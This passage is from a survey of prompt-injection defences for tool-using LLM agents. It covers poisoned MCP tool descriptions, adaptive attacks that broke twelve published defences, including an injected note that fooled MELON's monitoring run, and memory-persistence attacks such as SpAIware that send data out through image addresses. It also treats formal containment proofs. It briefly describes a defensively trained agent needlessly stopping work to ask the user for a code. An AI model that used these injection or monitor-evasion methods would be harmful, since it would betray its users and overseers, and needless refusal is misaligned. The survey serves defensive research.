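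Zheng and Yang's system requires evidence for every such change. A separate directory must sign a statement linking the merchant to the account, and the final check verifies it. In 2,560 simulated attacks, the full system allowed no harmful effect, while the best of the incomplete designs allowed one in 65.6% of cases. Zheng and Yang founded the company behind the system and chose the 32 kinds of fault tested. They present the figures as tests of whether the design works as specified, not as estimates of real attacks.

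Using the additional evidence also requires trusting more things, including the directory, the signing keys and whoever issues the original authority. As Zheng and Yang acknowledge, the chain cannot correct an error at its start, so it would preserve the false label on pasted text.

### Dishonest and defective tools

Agents increasingly get outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to discover and call the tools a server offers. The server supplies a description of each tool, which the planner reads to decide when and how to use the tool.

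*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes how an attacker can poison a tool by hiding instructions in its description. The instructions may be in invisible characters or in text the interface doesn't display, so a person reviewing the tool sees nothing wrong. The instructions can tell the model to prefer this tool over others or to put particular values into its calls. According to *MCP-ITP* (2026), Beurer-Kellner and Fischer were the first to show how serious the problem was for MCP.

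A threat model needs to treat poisoned tool descriptions separately from malicious bills because the descriptions enter the context when someone connects the tool, before the user has asked for anything. *MCP-ITP* reports that older injection texts mostly fail when an attacker moves them from a tool's results to its description. Sakib and colleagues' findings for GPT-4.1 agree, but Gemini-3-Flash was much more vulnerable to text in the description.

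FIDES's labels would not protect against malicious tool descriptions, because FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted and public. An operator could label them untrusted, but every model response takes on the labels of the descriptions the model has read, so the planner would be untrusted from its first step and could not authorize any consequential action. Somebody therefore has to review the descriptions before the agent sees them, and again if the server changes them.

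A tool's code may not do what its description says. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes tools whose harmless interface hides hostile code that runs with whatever access the operator has granted. AgentArmor explicitly puts such tools out of scope, and ScopeGate places all tools inside the trusted application. In both designs, a call could pass every check and still go to a payment tool that secretly sends the money elsewhere.

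Ordinary mistakes can also break the assumption that tools behave as specified. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 real MCP servers. Because these flaws were already known, the collection is not evidence of what share of servers has them. But it shows that operators have to check the assumption, preferably by limiting each tool's access to files, accounts and the network.

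### Policies that a model writes

A gate that enforces the wrong policy gives a false sense of security. Writing policies by hand takes time, and some designs have a language model write them instead. In Progent, fixed software checks each tool call against a set of rules, but a model writes the rules and may widen them after reading a tool's results. An attacker who can influence those results can try to get a harmful action permitted.

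Narisetty and colleagues tested this on three of AgentDojo's settings. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the policy. Their malicious text described the attacker's action as a routine step that someone had already authorized. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Condition | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
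| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack on the policy writer | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The attack on the policy writer did no better than the standard attack. This is some evidence in Progent's favour, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that the polite wording aimed at the policy writer probably also made the agent less likely to obey. A stronger attack might avoid that side effect. Progent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task, a considerable overhead for a small agent.

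Mellafe Zuvic would rule out the design regardless of these results. He requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output at any stage, including the operator's first draft, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. This suits a payment agent with a few suppliers, but a general assistant that deals with new people every day would be hard to run on hand-maintained lists. One compromise is to let a model write rules only from the user's request, never from tool results.

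People also make mistakes when they write policies. In an early version of ScopeGate, the check that compared the amount with the ceiling let through "NaN", a special value that means "not a number". Mellafe Zuvic found the flaw with his own tests and fixed it. A short, deterministic gate makes such errors easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee a correct policy.

### Approval by people who are tired or uninformed

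When a rule cannot settle a case, designers usually ask the user to decide, assuming the user will understand the request and consider it properly. As a reason not to rely on user approval for critical work, Costa and colleagues cite confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit. Fokou worries that attackers will cause this fatigue deliberately by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one. Parallax therefore limits how often it asks the user, and blocks an action if nobody answers within 300 seconds.

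Fewer approval requests help only if each one gives the user enough information to decide. In Microsoft's framework, the prompt names the blocked tool and the label that caused the block. If an agent wants to post a comment after reading private data, the user cannot judge the risk without seeing the comment. Microsoft lists this lack of detail among the feature's current limitations.

The system in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's memory and trusts only text the user typed and values the user has confirmed. Before an outside value reaches a sensitive tool, the system shows the user that exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Jiang and colleagues prove, using software that checks each step of the proof, that every argument of a sensitive call was either typed by the user or confirmed for that tool.

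The theorem guarantees less than a user might expect, because a confirmation covers a value and a tool but not the task, the date or the other arguments in the call. Suppose the user approves a payment of $20 to one supplier and a payment of $20,000 to another. The theorem would not rule out a later payment of $20,000 to the first supplier, because the user has confirmed both that amount and that supplier for the payment tool. The theorem also does not establish that a confirmed value is correct. A user shown the exact account number from a forged bill may have no way of knowing that it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues also allow a language model to make the decision in the user's place, which avoids fatigue but means the operator must also trust the model.

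### Trusted values in the wrong place

All these failures involve hostile text or code, or at least give it an opening. An agent can also do harm when every source is honest. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. The address passes a check on its origin because the directory is trusted and nobody has injected anything, and the agent sends confidential figures to the wrong people.

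Ameur and colleagues call such a value trusted but unauthorized. Their system, IntentFlow, compares each important argument with what the user asked for:

1. A language model reads the user's request and lists what it authorizes, such as the action and the recipient. A directory of aliases turns "my manager" into an address.
2. IntentFlow traces each argument in the proposed call to its source.
3. It looks up the argument's role. Recipients, attachments, file paths, meeting participants and network addresses are "authority-bearing", because changing one changes whom or what the call reaches. The body of an email is content.
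4. It blocks the call if an authority-bearing argument fails either of two tests, or in some versions asks the user.
5. It computes a fingerprint of the approved call and checks it again just before execution, so that nothing can alter the call in between.

The two tests in the fourth step form the paper's definition of a safe argument. For a value v in argument a, with user's intent I and provenance policy P, the argument is safe if and only if

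IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from. A check on provenance alone applies only the second half of the formula, and the legal team's address passes that half.

Ameur and colleagues tested several checks on 50 harmful calls whose wrong value came from trusted material, and on 50 legitimate tasks. They wrote their own simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent, so those results do not measure the original systems.

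| Check | Harmful calls executed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Progent-style | 39 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| CaMeL-style | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The CaMeL-style check accepted a value only if the user had written it out in full, so it refused requests that named a person or a service by an alias. IntentFlow's directory solved that problem.

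In a further test, Ameur and colleagues used trusted documents that contained a block of outside text, as an internal report might quote a customer's email. Because the provenance check gave each document a single label, it treated the outside text as trusted and let all 40 attacks execute, while IntentFlow's strictest version let none execute.

On the main benchmark of 200 attacks, which includes ordinary injections, 50.5% succeeded against provenance checks alone and 12.0% succeeded against IntentFlow. IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments. The 24 attacks that succeeded against it changed only the content of a message or file, which is outside its claimed protection. With GPT-4o mini as a live planner, the agent proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17.

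These results depend on information that a real system would have to work out. In the controlled tests, IntentFlow received a correct list of what the user had authorized, the correct role of every argument, and correct labels for injected documents. When Ameur and colleagues used software to infer the roles of 150 arguments from other companies' tools, the software missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones, and a missed argument escapes the strict check. IntentFlow completed only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks in a separate test with network addresses that it often could not resolve. Asking the user raised this to 28, but the test assumed the user always answered correctly.

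Pasted text is a problem for IntentFlow, as it is for other designs, because IntentFlow accepts any recipient or file path that appears in the request. It also trusts its alias directory, which people maintain by hand. If the user's manager left last month and nobody has updated the entry, IntentFlow will treat the old address as authorized by the user and allow the summary to be sent there.

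## Why few designers claim to eliminate prompt injection

Nearly all the checks described so far exist because a planner may follow a stranger's instructions, and many would be unnecessary if it never did. Few designers claim to eliminate prompt injection, which would mean that no such attack could steer the planner. Tests cannot prove this, and defences that seemed close to achieving it have failed against attackers who studied them.

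### The elimination claim

The claim is that for every input an attacker can supply, the planner acts as it would have acted without the injected instruction. Let H be a context without injected instructions, A(H) the set of contexts an attacker can make from it by adding some, and π the planner's policy, as before. Elimination then requires

π(· | H′) = π(· | H) for every H and every H′ in A(H)

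A planner that abandons the user's task whenever it notices a suspicious sentence fails this condition, even if the attacker gains nothing else. Even if a planner met the condition, it could still pay the forged bill described under assets, because the bill contains no instructions.

Users do not need identical probabilities, because an extra sentence in a bill may harmlessly change the wording of a reply. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) use a looser condition in *RAISED*, which presents a training method. They consider only whether the user's task succeeds and whether the attacker's goal is achieved. The trained model should produce each combination of these outcomes as often on the injected context as the original model does on the clean one. They train towards this condition but do not claim to have reached it for every input.

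A fixed test cannot establish the claim that a defence stops every prompt injection. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible passages of 20 tokens, and the original AgentDojo has 629 security cases. If a defence stopped all 629, and they were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate of attacks would probably be below 0.5%. But attackers search for a text that works rather than choosing at random, and a single success refutes the claim.

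Cryptographers face the same difficulty and handle it by proving statements about all attackers with limited computing power. Such a proof needs a mathematical account of what breaking the system would involve, and nobody has one for a large language model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, without such an account, a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

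### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break each of twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

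In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores how well each works against the defended system, and uses the promising ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the texts and another rates the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 attempts per case. A second version trains the attacking model through reinforcement learning, and a third uses the target model's internal calculations. Nasr and colleagues also ran a prize competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

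| Kind of defence | Idea | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mark part of the text, repeat the user's request or add a protective prompt | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Training | Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Have a separate classifier screen the text | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
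| Hidden test | Look for a reaction the attacker cannot anticipate | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The rates come from different benchmarks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. They do show that the earlier 0% results were weak evidence of security. AgentDojo's standard attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence.

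The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the outside text, so MELON raises an alarm. The search attack added a note telling any system that was only summarizing the file to ignore the instructions above the note. The second run then did not repeat the tool calls, and MELON raised no alarm. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing the design raised this to 95%.

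Many other successful injections looked like office routine. One said that company policy required the agent to log a rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file. A filter that blocked such sentences would also block much ordinary mail. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, already cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%.

The human attackers did even better than the search program. Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the program succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on every one. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, and most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, for example, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. A designer who claims to have eliminated prompt injection still has to consider the attackers' collective success,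 because others can easily copy one person's successful text.

Some of the automated attackers had more help than a criminal would usually get. Against the filters, the search program had access to the classifier's confidence score. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Nasr and colleagues left out designs like CaMeL, which fix the plan before the agent reads anything, because their design rules out most of the chosen attacks. The results are therefore evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognize or resist bad text, but they provide little evidence about checks outside the model.

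### What repeated attempts reveal

Developers now often report how the success rate of attacks grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the best-known series, which is 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at one hundred. Narisetty and colleagues describe these as coding results, and the background section repeated that description, but it appears to be a mistake. Anthropic's system card for the model, a document of test results published with the release in November 2025, uses one, ten and a hundred attempts for the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of general tool use. For coding, the card reports a different test, in which attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time at one attempt and 10.0% at two hundred when the model reasoned at length before acting.

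If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table compares this with the reported rates, including two from 2026.

| Model and test | One attempt | Reported rate for more attempts | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 63.0% at 100 | 99% |
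| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% at 200 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

The reported rates are lower in every row, which suggests that some cases are much harder to attack than others. The tool-use figures fit a simple model in which 37% of cases are immune and each attempt on the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Three numbers cannot establish that the cases divide this way, and a gradual range of difficulty could produce a similar curve.

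The 37% would not be safe from new attacks either. Gray Swan drew its texts from a public competition and chose ones that had worked on several models, so the curve shows what happens as an attacker works through existing texts. An attacker who wrote a new text for one of the resistant cases might still succeed.

For the operator of the bill-paying agent, the average matters less than whether paying bills is one of the vulnerable cases. If it is, a sender who tries a hundred times will very probably succeed. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic notes that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. At a success rate of 0.2%, if ten thousand agents read such pages, about twenty would be compromised on average, although a particular text might work on nearly all of them or on none.

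### The case for making models resistant

Resistance is still worth pursuing, and some models have become much harder to attack. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results Anthropic published in July. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test. For Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's additional safeguards, VentureBeat had reported a hijacking rate of about 31% in a browser test that also used 129 web environments.

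That is a large improvement that operators should take seriously when choosing a model, but it does not show that prompt injection has been eliminated. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The 2.0% figure may also understate what an adaptive attacker could do, because the benchmark behind it appears to be another fixed collection. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes it as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

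Newer models are not always more resistant. In the same comparison, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, barely below the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. In coding tests, Anthropic's own models even appear to have become less resistant. Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, succeeded on 0.3% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 and, according to VentureBeat, on 7.03% against Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with safeguards. The later model may have been weaker, but Gray Swan keeps improving Shade, so the attacks may have been better. A fair comparison between generations needs the same attacker for both.

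Resistance also makes attacks more expensive to prepare. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that an automated search succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks developed on the small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. An attacker therefore needs access to the target model, which costs money and gives its provider a chance to notice the attack.

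#### Training with RAISED

Training a model to resist injections can make it less useful by teaching it to distrust everything a tool returns. Dhouib and colleagues describe an agent that had to change a password using a verification code. The original model found the code with its tools and finished the job. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task alone.

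RAISED, which they published in October 2026, tries to avoid this by using the model's own behaviour as the target:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents small tasks with working tools, a user request and a program that checks for success. Many of the tasks require it to follow legitimate guidance in a tool's output.
2. The frozen copy solves each task, and the procedure records the probabilities it gave to each possible next token.
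3. In a separate call, the same model writes injections for some of the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request.
4. A second copy, the student, reads either the clean or the injected version and learns to reproduce the probabilities recorded on the clean one.

The training minimizes the sum, over the recorded positions i, of

D(qᵢ ‖ p(· | h′ᵢ))

where qᵢ is the frozen model's recorded distribution, p is the student's, and h′ᵢ is the clean or injected text up to that point. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The student therefore gets a penalty for obeying the injection and also for becoming more cautious than the original model.

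On Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, RAISED reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. With no attack present, the model completed 83.5% of tasks, down from 84.5%, while its completion rate under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. SecAlign++, an earlier training method, reached a similar attack success rate, but the model completed 77.3% of tasks when there was no attack. On another model, Nemotron, doubling the number of SecAlign++ training steps lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the score on one programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

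RAISED is a convincing way to gain resistance without losing usefulness, but the evidence for its security is weaker because all these attacks were fixed in advance. SecAlign++ comes from the same research as MetaSecAlign, which stopped 98% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but failed against 96% of adaptive ones. On Qwen3.8-27B, RAISED and Spotlighting both scored 0.9% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues broke Spotlighting almost completely, so a low score on this test evidently cannot distinguish a strong defence from a weak one.

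Dhouib and colleagues tried an adaptive attack program. For most combinations of model and defence, none of its texts earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They do not count this as evidence of robustness and call the question open.

#### Tasks that no outside rule can describe

The best argument for resistant models may be that some harms involve nothing a monitor can check. When planted text leads an agent to recommend a particular supplier, as in the example under assets, a rule could restrict who receives the recommendation, but no simple rule could test whether it is honest. The attacks that got past IntentFlow were also of this kind.

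Programming has the same problem. An agent that repairs software must be able to edit the code, and an injected edit that weakens a password check uses the same tool as a genuine repair. Tests and human review may catch the injected edit, but a policy on tool calls probably will not. For such work, a model that usually ignores injected instructions is often the main protection available.

### What developers and agencies say about a solution

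The organisations with the most experience of prompt injection have been cautious about promising to eliminate it. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 that it was publishing its results "to demonstrate meaningful progress, not to claim the problem is solved". It expected that determined attackers with enough time would succeed more often than the attacks in its tests. The following month, David C warned in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a complete fix may never come.

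OpenAI took a similar position that December, saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). The admission carries some weight because a company that sells agents would benefit from being able to say the opposite. Like David C's warning, it is a forecast and does not prove that a fully resistant model is impossible.

The Opus 5 results have made public discussion more optimistic. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Opus 5 is nearly immune to browser injection in the company's own software. The broader suggestion that the model "may have solved" the problem comes from The Decoder's headline. An operator who runs the model with different tools and safeguards cannot assume the same result.

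Google DeepMind researchers helped write both *The Attacker Moves Second* and *RAISED*. Neither paper states a company position on whether prompt injection can be solved, but both treat resistance to it as incomplete protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks but insufficient on their own. *RAISED* recommends its method as one layer of defence and advises operators to keep access controls, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) and least privilege in place around the trained model.

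## What a containment claim says and how it can be proved

The access controls and sandboxing that *RAISED* recommends can support a claim that holds even if the model obeys every injection it reads. This is a containment claim. Under assumptions A, whatever the planner outputs, the agent's effects stay within a stated set E:

A ⟹ Effects(π, u) ∈ E, for every π and every u

Here π is any policy the planner might follow, and u is any text the attacker can supply. Effects(π, u) is the sequence of consequential actions in the resulting run, and E is the set of sequences the designer accepts. E contains sequences rather than single actions because ten payments may each be acceptable but together exceed a monthly limit.

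For the bill-paying agent, A might be that the payment software checks every payment, that only the user can edit the list of suppliers, and that nothing else holds the bank credentials. E might allow up to ten payments a month, each of at most £500 and to one of five suppliers. An attacker with complete control of the planner could then send up to £5,000 a month to those suppliers, but nothing to any other account.

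Elimination is a claim about the planner, so a single successful injection refutes it even if a gate blocks the resulting payment. A containment claim remains true even if the planner tries to pay a thief a thousand times, provided no payment goes out. "Reduces risk" is weaker than either claim because it describes an average over some collection of attacks. If a filter stops 95 attacks in 100, the claim that it reduces risk is still true even though five get through.

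### A proof that ignores the model

Simple containment claims are easy to prove. Suppose a gate checks each proposed payment together with the payments already made, and accepts it only if the resulting sequence is in E. Before the first call, the sequence is empty, and the empty sequence is in E. Now suppose the sequence is in E after k calls, and the planner proposes any further call. If the gate refuses it, the sequence does not change. If the gate accepts it, the new sequence is in E by the gate's rule. By induction, the sequence is in E after any number of calls.

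*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses the same kind of induction to cover every finite run of an adversarial model, with safety rules written by people and checked by a solver. The proof assumes that the formal description of the agent's intent is faithful to the natural language it came from, and that the model can neither read nor alter the monitor. The paper acknowledges that translating natural language into the formal description is still a research problem. Most of the difficulty in containment lies in assumptions like these, since the induction takes only a few lines.

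This proof works for payments because one run is enough to show whether a payment broke the rules. Leaks are harder to judge, because an outgoing email that reads "Tuesday at three" may reveal the user's diary or be a stock phrase, and nobody can tell which from the email alone. The email leaks information about the diary if the attacker would have received a different message had the diary been different, so a definition of leaking has to compare two runs.

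### Why noninterference is too strong

The classical definition that compares runs is noninterference. Take any two runs in which the attacker sends the same text but the user's secrets differ. Noninterference requires the attacker to observe the same thing in both:

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) ⟹ Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

Act(r) is the attacker's inputs in run r, and Obs(r) is what the attacker sees. An agent with this property reveals nothing about the secrets.

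Many useful agents violate it in normal use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. An attacker who sends a request gets a reply that depends on the user's calendar, so the assistant violates the property even if no injection succeeds.

The traditional remedy is declassification, in which someone writes a policy that lists what the program may release. An agent would need a new policy for every task. Each policy would also describe everything the agent may disclose, whereas the designer of a defence mostly wants to know what else an injection could cause it to disclose.

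*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) keeps noninterference but weakens it selectively. It presents a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs about the interpreter that calls the model, so the guarantee holds for every agent written in the language. A developer who relaxes the rules on integrity keeps the guarantee on confidentiality, and vice versa. The guarantee is probabilistic because language models behave randomly, and it does not cover what an attacker learns from whether a program finishes. This approach suits tasks where someone can specify in advance what may be released.

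### Security relative to a reference agent

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, replaces the release policy with a comparison. It covers plan-then-execute agents, in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any outside text. A language model then does the steps that need one, such as summarizing an email. It may follow instructions in the text it reads. A runtime monitor allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

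The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys outside text, though it still reads it as data. A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker inputs and different observations. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is already a leak of the reference:

for all runs r₁, r₂ of the real agent that leak, there are runs v₁, v₂ of the reference that also leak, where each vᵢ has the same secrets and starting memory as rᵢ

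The two reference runs must have the same attacker inputs, but these may differ from the inputs in the real runs. For example, the attacker may have sent a different email in the reference runs. Allowing this difference permits intended disclosures.

#### Leaky Summariser and Fenced Summariser

Dongol demonstrates the definition on small example agents. In Leaky Summariser, Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The run goes like this:

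1. The agent reads Alice's account number, which is the secret.
2. It reads the email, in which the attacker has written an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the page's address.
3. The plan's next step is the summary. The model obeys the email instead and requests the page.
4. The monitor allows the request because the agent holds the fetching tool.

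If the account number were different, the attacker's server would receive a different request. The reference agent never fetches anything, so no pair of its runs can reproduce this leak, and Leaky Summariser is therefore insecure.

Fenced Summariser changes only the monitor, which now keeps a set of permitted tools. The set starts as {Fetch, Inbox}, and the monitor removes Fetch as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The model can still request the page in step 3, but the monitor denies the request and the attacker sees nothing. Alice loses nothing here because the plan never needed Fetch.

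#### Meeting Reply and Reset Code

In Meeting Reply, Alice lets the agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The attacker's email contains the line "send your calendar" but doesn't ask for a meeting, and the model obeys it. The agent has done something Alice did not authorize, but it is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have got the same calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting.

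Reset Code adds one private item, a password reset code, to the agent's memory. The injection now also includes a request for the code, and the model includes the code in its output. No email would make the reference send the code, so this agent fails. The verdict on Meeting Reply therefore applies to one injection, "send your calendar", and does not cover other injections or an agent that holds more data.

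#### Where the fence goes

A plan can also enforce containment itself by calling a Lock command that removes the Send tool for the rest of the run. This works only if the plan calls Lock before the first untrusted read.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected Send can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret, if the call comes just before the lock |
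| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in memory from earlier work |
| Early Fence | Lock before reading the email | Nothing |

A designer could easily choose Middle Fence by mistake, because its lock comes before the secret they had in mind. Early Fence is secure regardless of what the model treats as an instruction or when it obeys, provided each injection causes only one call.

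#### Approving a tool and approving a call

Blocking an agent from sending anything doesn't work if it must send something after reading a stranger's email. The usual alternative is to ask the user for approval, and how much that helps depends on exactly what the user approves.

In Tool Approval, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and her approval permits the next Send call, whatever it contains. The email is from an attacker and contains a request for her private data. If the model follows that request after Alice has approved the reply but before the plan sends it, the private data goes out. The injected call also uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. A budget of one Send per run has the same weakness, because the agent can use it on the attacker's message unless the plan makes its own call before reading anything untrusted.

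In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text of her reply. An injected call passes only if it sends that text, so the attacker receives only the approved reply. An attacker who can time messages can still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply, because if it does, the injected call succeeds and the reply arrives one step early. Most users could accept this small leak, whereas the leak in Tool Approval can reveal anything in memory.

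### The fence theorem

The examples each concern one agent. The fence theorem covers every plan, under these conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- No trusted input gives any of those tools back.
- Each injected instruction makes a single tool call, and the agent does not store the result.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It cannot decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers.
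- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.
- The run ends.

Any such agent is relatively secure, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The proof shows that, throughout the run, the fenced tools are unavailable whenever the model's context contains untrusted text. Every injected call is therefore silently denied while the reference agent waits. Both agents take all other steps together, with the monitor in the same state, so the attacker sees the same messages from each.

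An agent that runs in an endless loop eventually needs its tools back. Returning them while the old email is still in the context reopens the leak, so Dongol returns them only after a fresh session has emptied the context. The theorem then also requires that the model not keep obeying injections forever, because otherwise the plan would never advance.

The fence blocks legitimate work if the plan needs a fenced tool after the first untrusted read. Dongol models a reported attack in which an issue filed on a public code repository led an agent to publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. Revoking the pull-request tool after the agent reads the first issue stops the attack. But the user had asked the agent to address the issues, and the fence would also block any pull request needed to do that, which may well be required.

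The bill-paying agent has the same problem, because it has to pay after reading the bill. If the fence leaves the payment tool available, the theorem no longer covers injections that call it. A designer could give each supplier a separate payment tool and fence all but the one the user named, as Dongol does with mail recipients in another example. The theorem would still not cover an injected second payment to the named supplier.

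### The three axes of the threat model

Dongol sorts the attacker's powers along three axes, and each verdict holds only for a stated position on all three.

*Observation* is what the attacker sees of the agent, which may include refusals as well as timing. In Permission Probe, an injection calls an internal tool that a private setting either allows or forbids. An attacker who cannot see the tool learns nothing, but one who sees an error message learns the setting. The basic level of observation misses some leaks because it compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads. Suppose an injection fetches a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The attacker receives one request or none and could tell from this whether the secret is 0, but the definition does not count this as a leak at the basic level.

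*Control* is how the attacker steers the model. PlanTERS lets the attacker choose which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. Spotlighting, which marks outside text and asks the model not to obey it, fails under this assumption because the attacker may choose a model that reads marked text as another model reads plain text. Spotlighting is secure if the model never obeys marked text, but no proof about the surrounding software can establish that. Nasr and colleagues achieved a 99% success rate against Spotlighting, which suggests that PlanTERS's pessimistic assumption is more realistic.

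*Injection* is what an obeyed instruction does. It may make one call, run a whole program, or only corrupt an answer that the plan uses. In Poisoned Variable, an injected program makes no calls. It copies a secret into the variable that holds the reply, and the plan's own Send call delivers it. Because that call is legitimate, a fence does not help, but discarding whatever the injected program writes does. For sandboxed programs, a version of the fence theorem holds if the fence covers reads as well as calls.

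### Seven deployment assumptions

The theorems are about a mathematical model of an agent. They apply to real software only if the software meets seven assumptions, which make up A in this containment claim.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change steps | The model itself writes the Send call and changes the recipient |
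| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | The agent runs a browser that the monitor does not control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | A search feature adds an email to the context first |
| Silent denials | The attacker cannot see a refused request | An error message or public log shows it |
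| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | Showing the user an answer loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text | The agent keeps a memory between sessions |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources the agent treats as trusted | The calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

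EchoLeak would have broken the assumption of limited observation, since the stolen data left when the victim's browser loaded an image. Dongol also models SpAIware, a 2024 attack in which a document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded the instruction in every later conversation and sent the user's messages out through image addresses. In the model, the attack succeeds because the fence gives back the image tool at each new session and treats the saved memory as harmless. The guarantee holds again if loading memory counts as an untrusted read.

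Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the whole theory, which is about 31,600 lines long. Dongol produced the proofs with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, but this matters little for their validity because Isabelle checks every step. A checked proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning from definitions to theorem. Engineers still have to inspect their particular product to find out whether it has silent denials or a clean memory.

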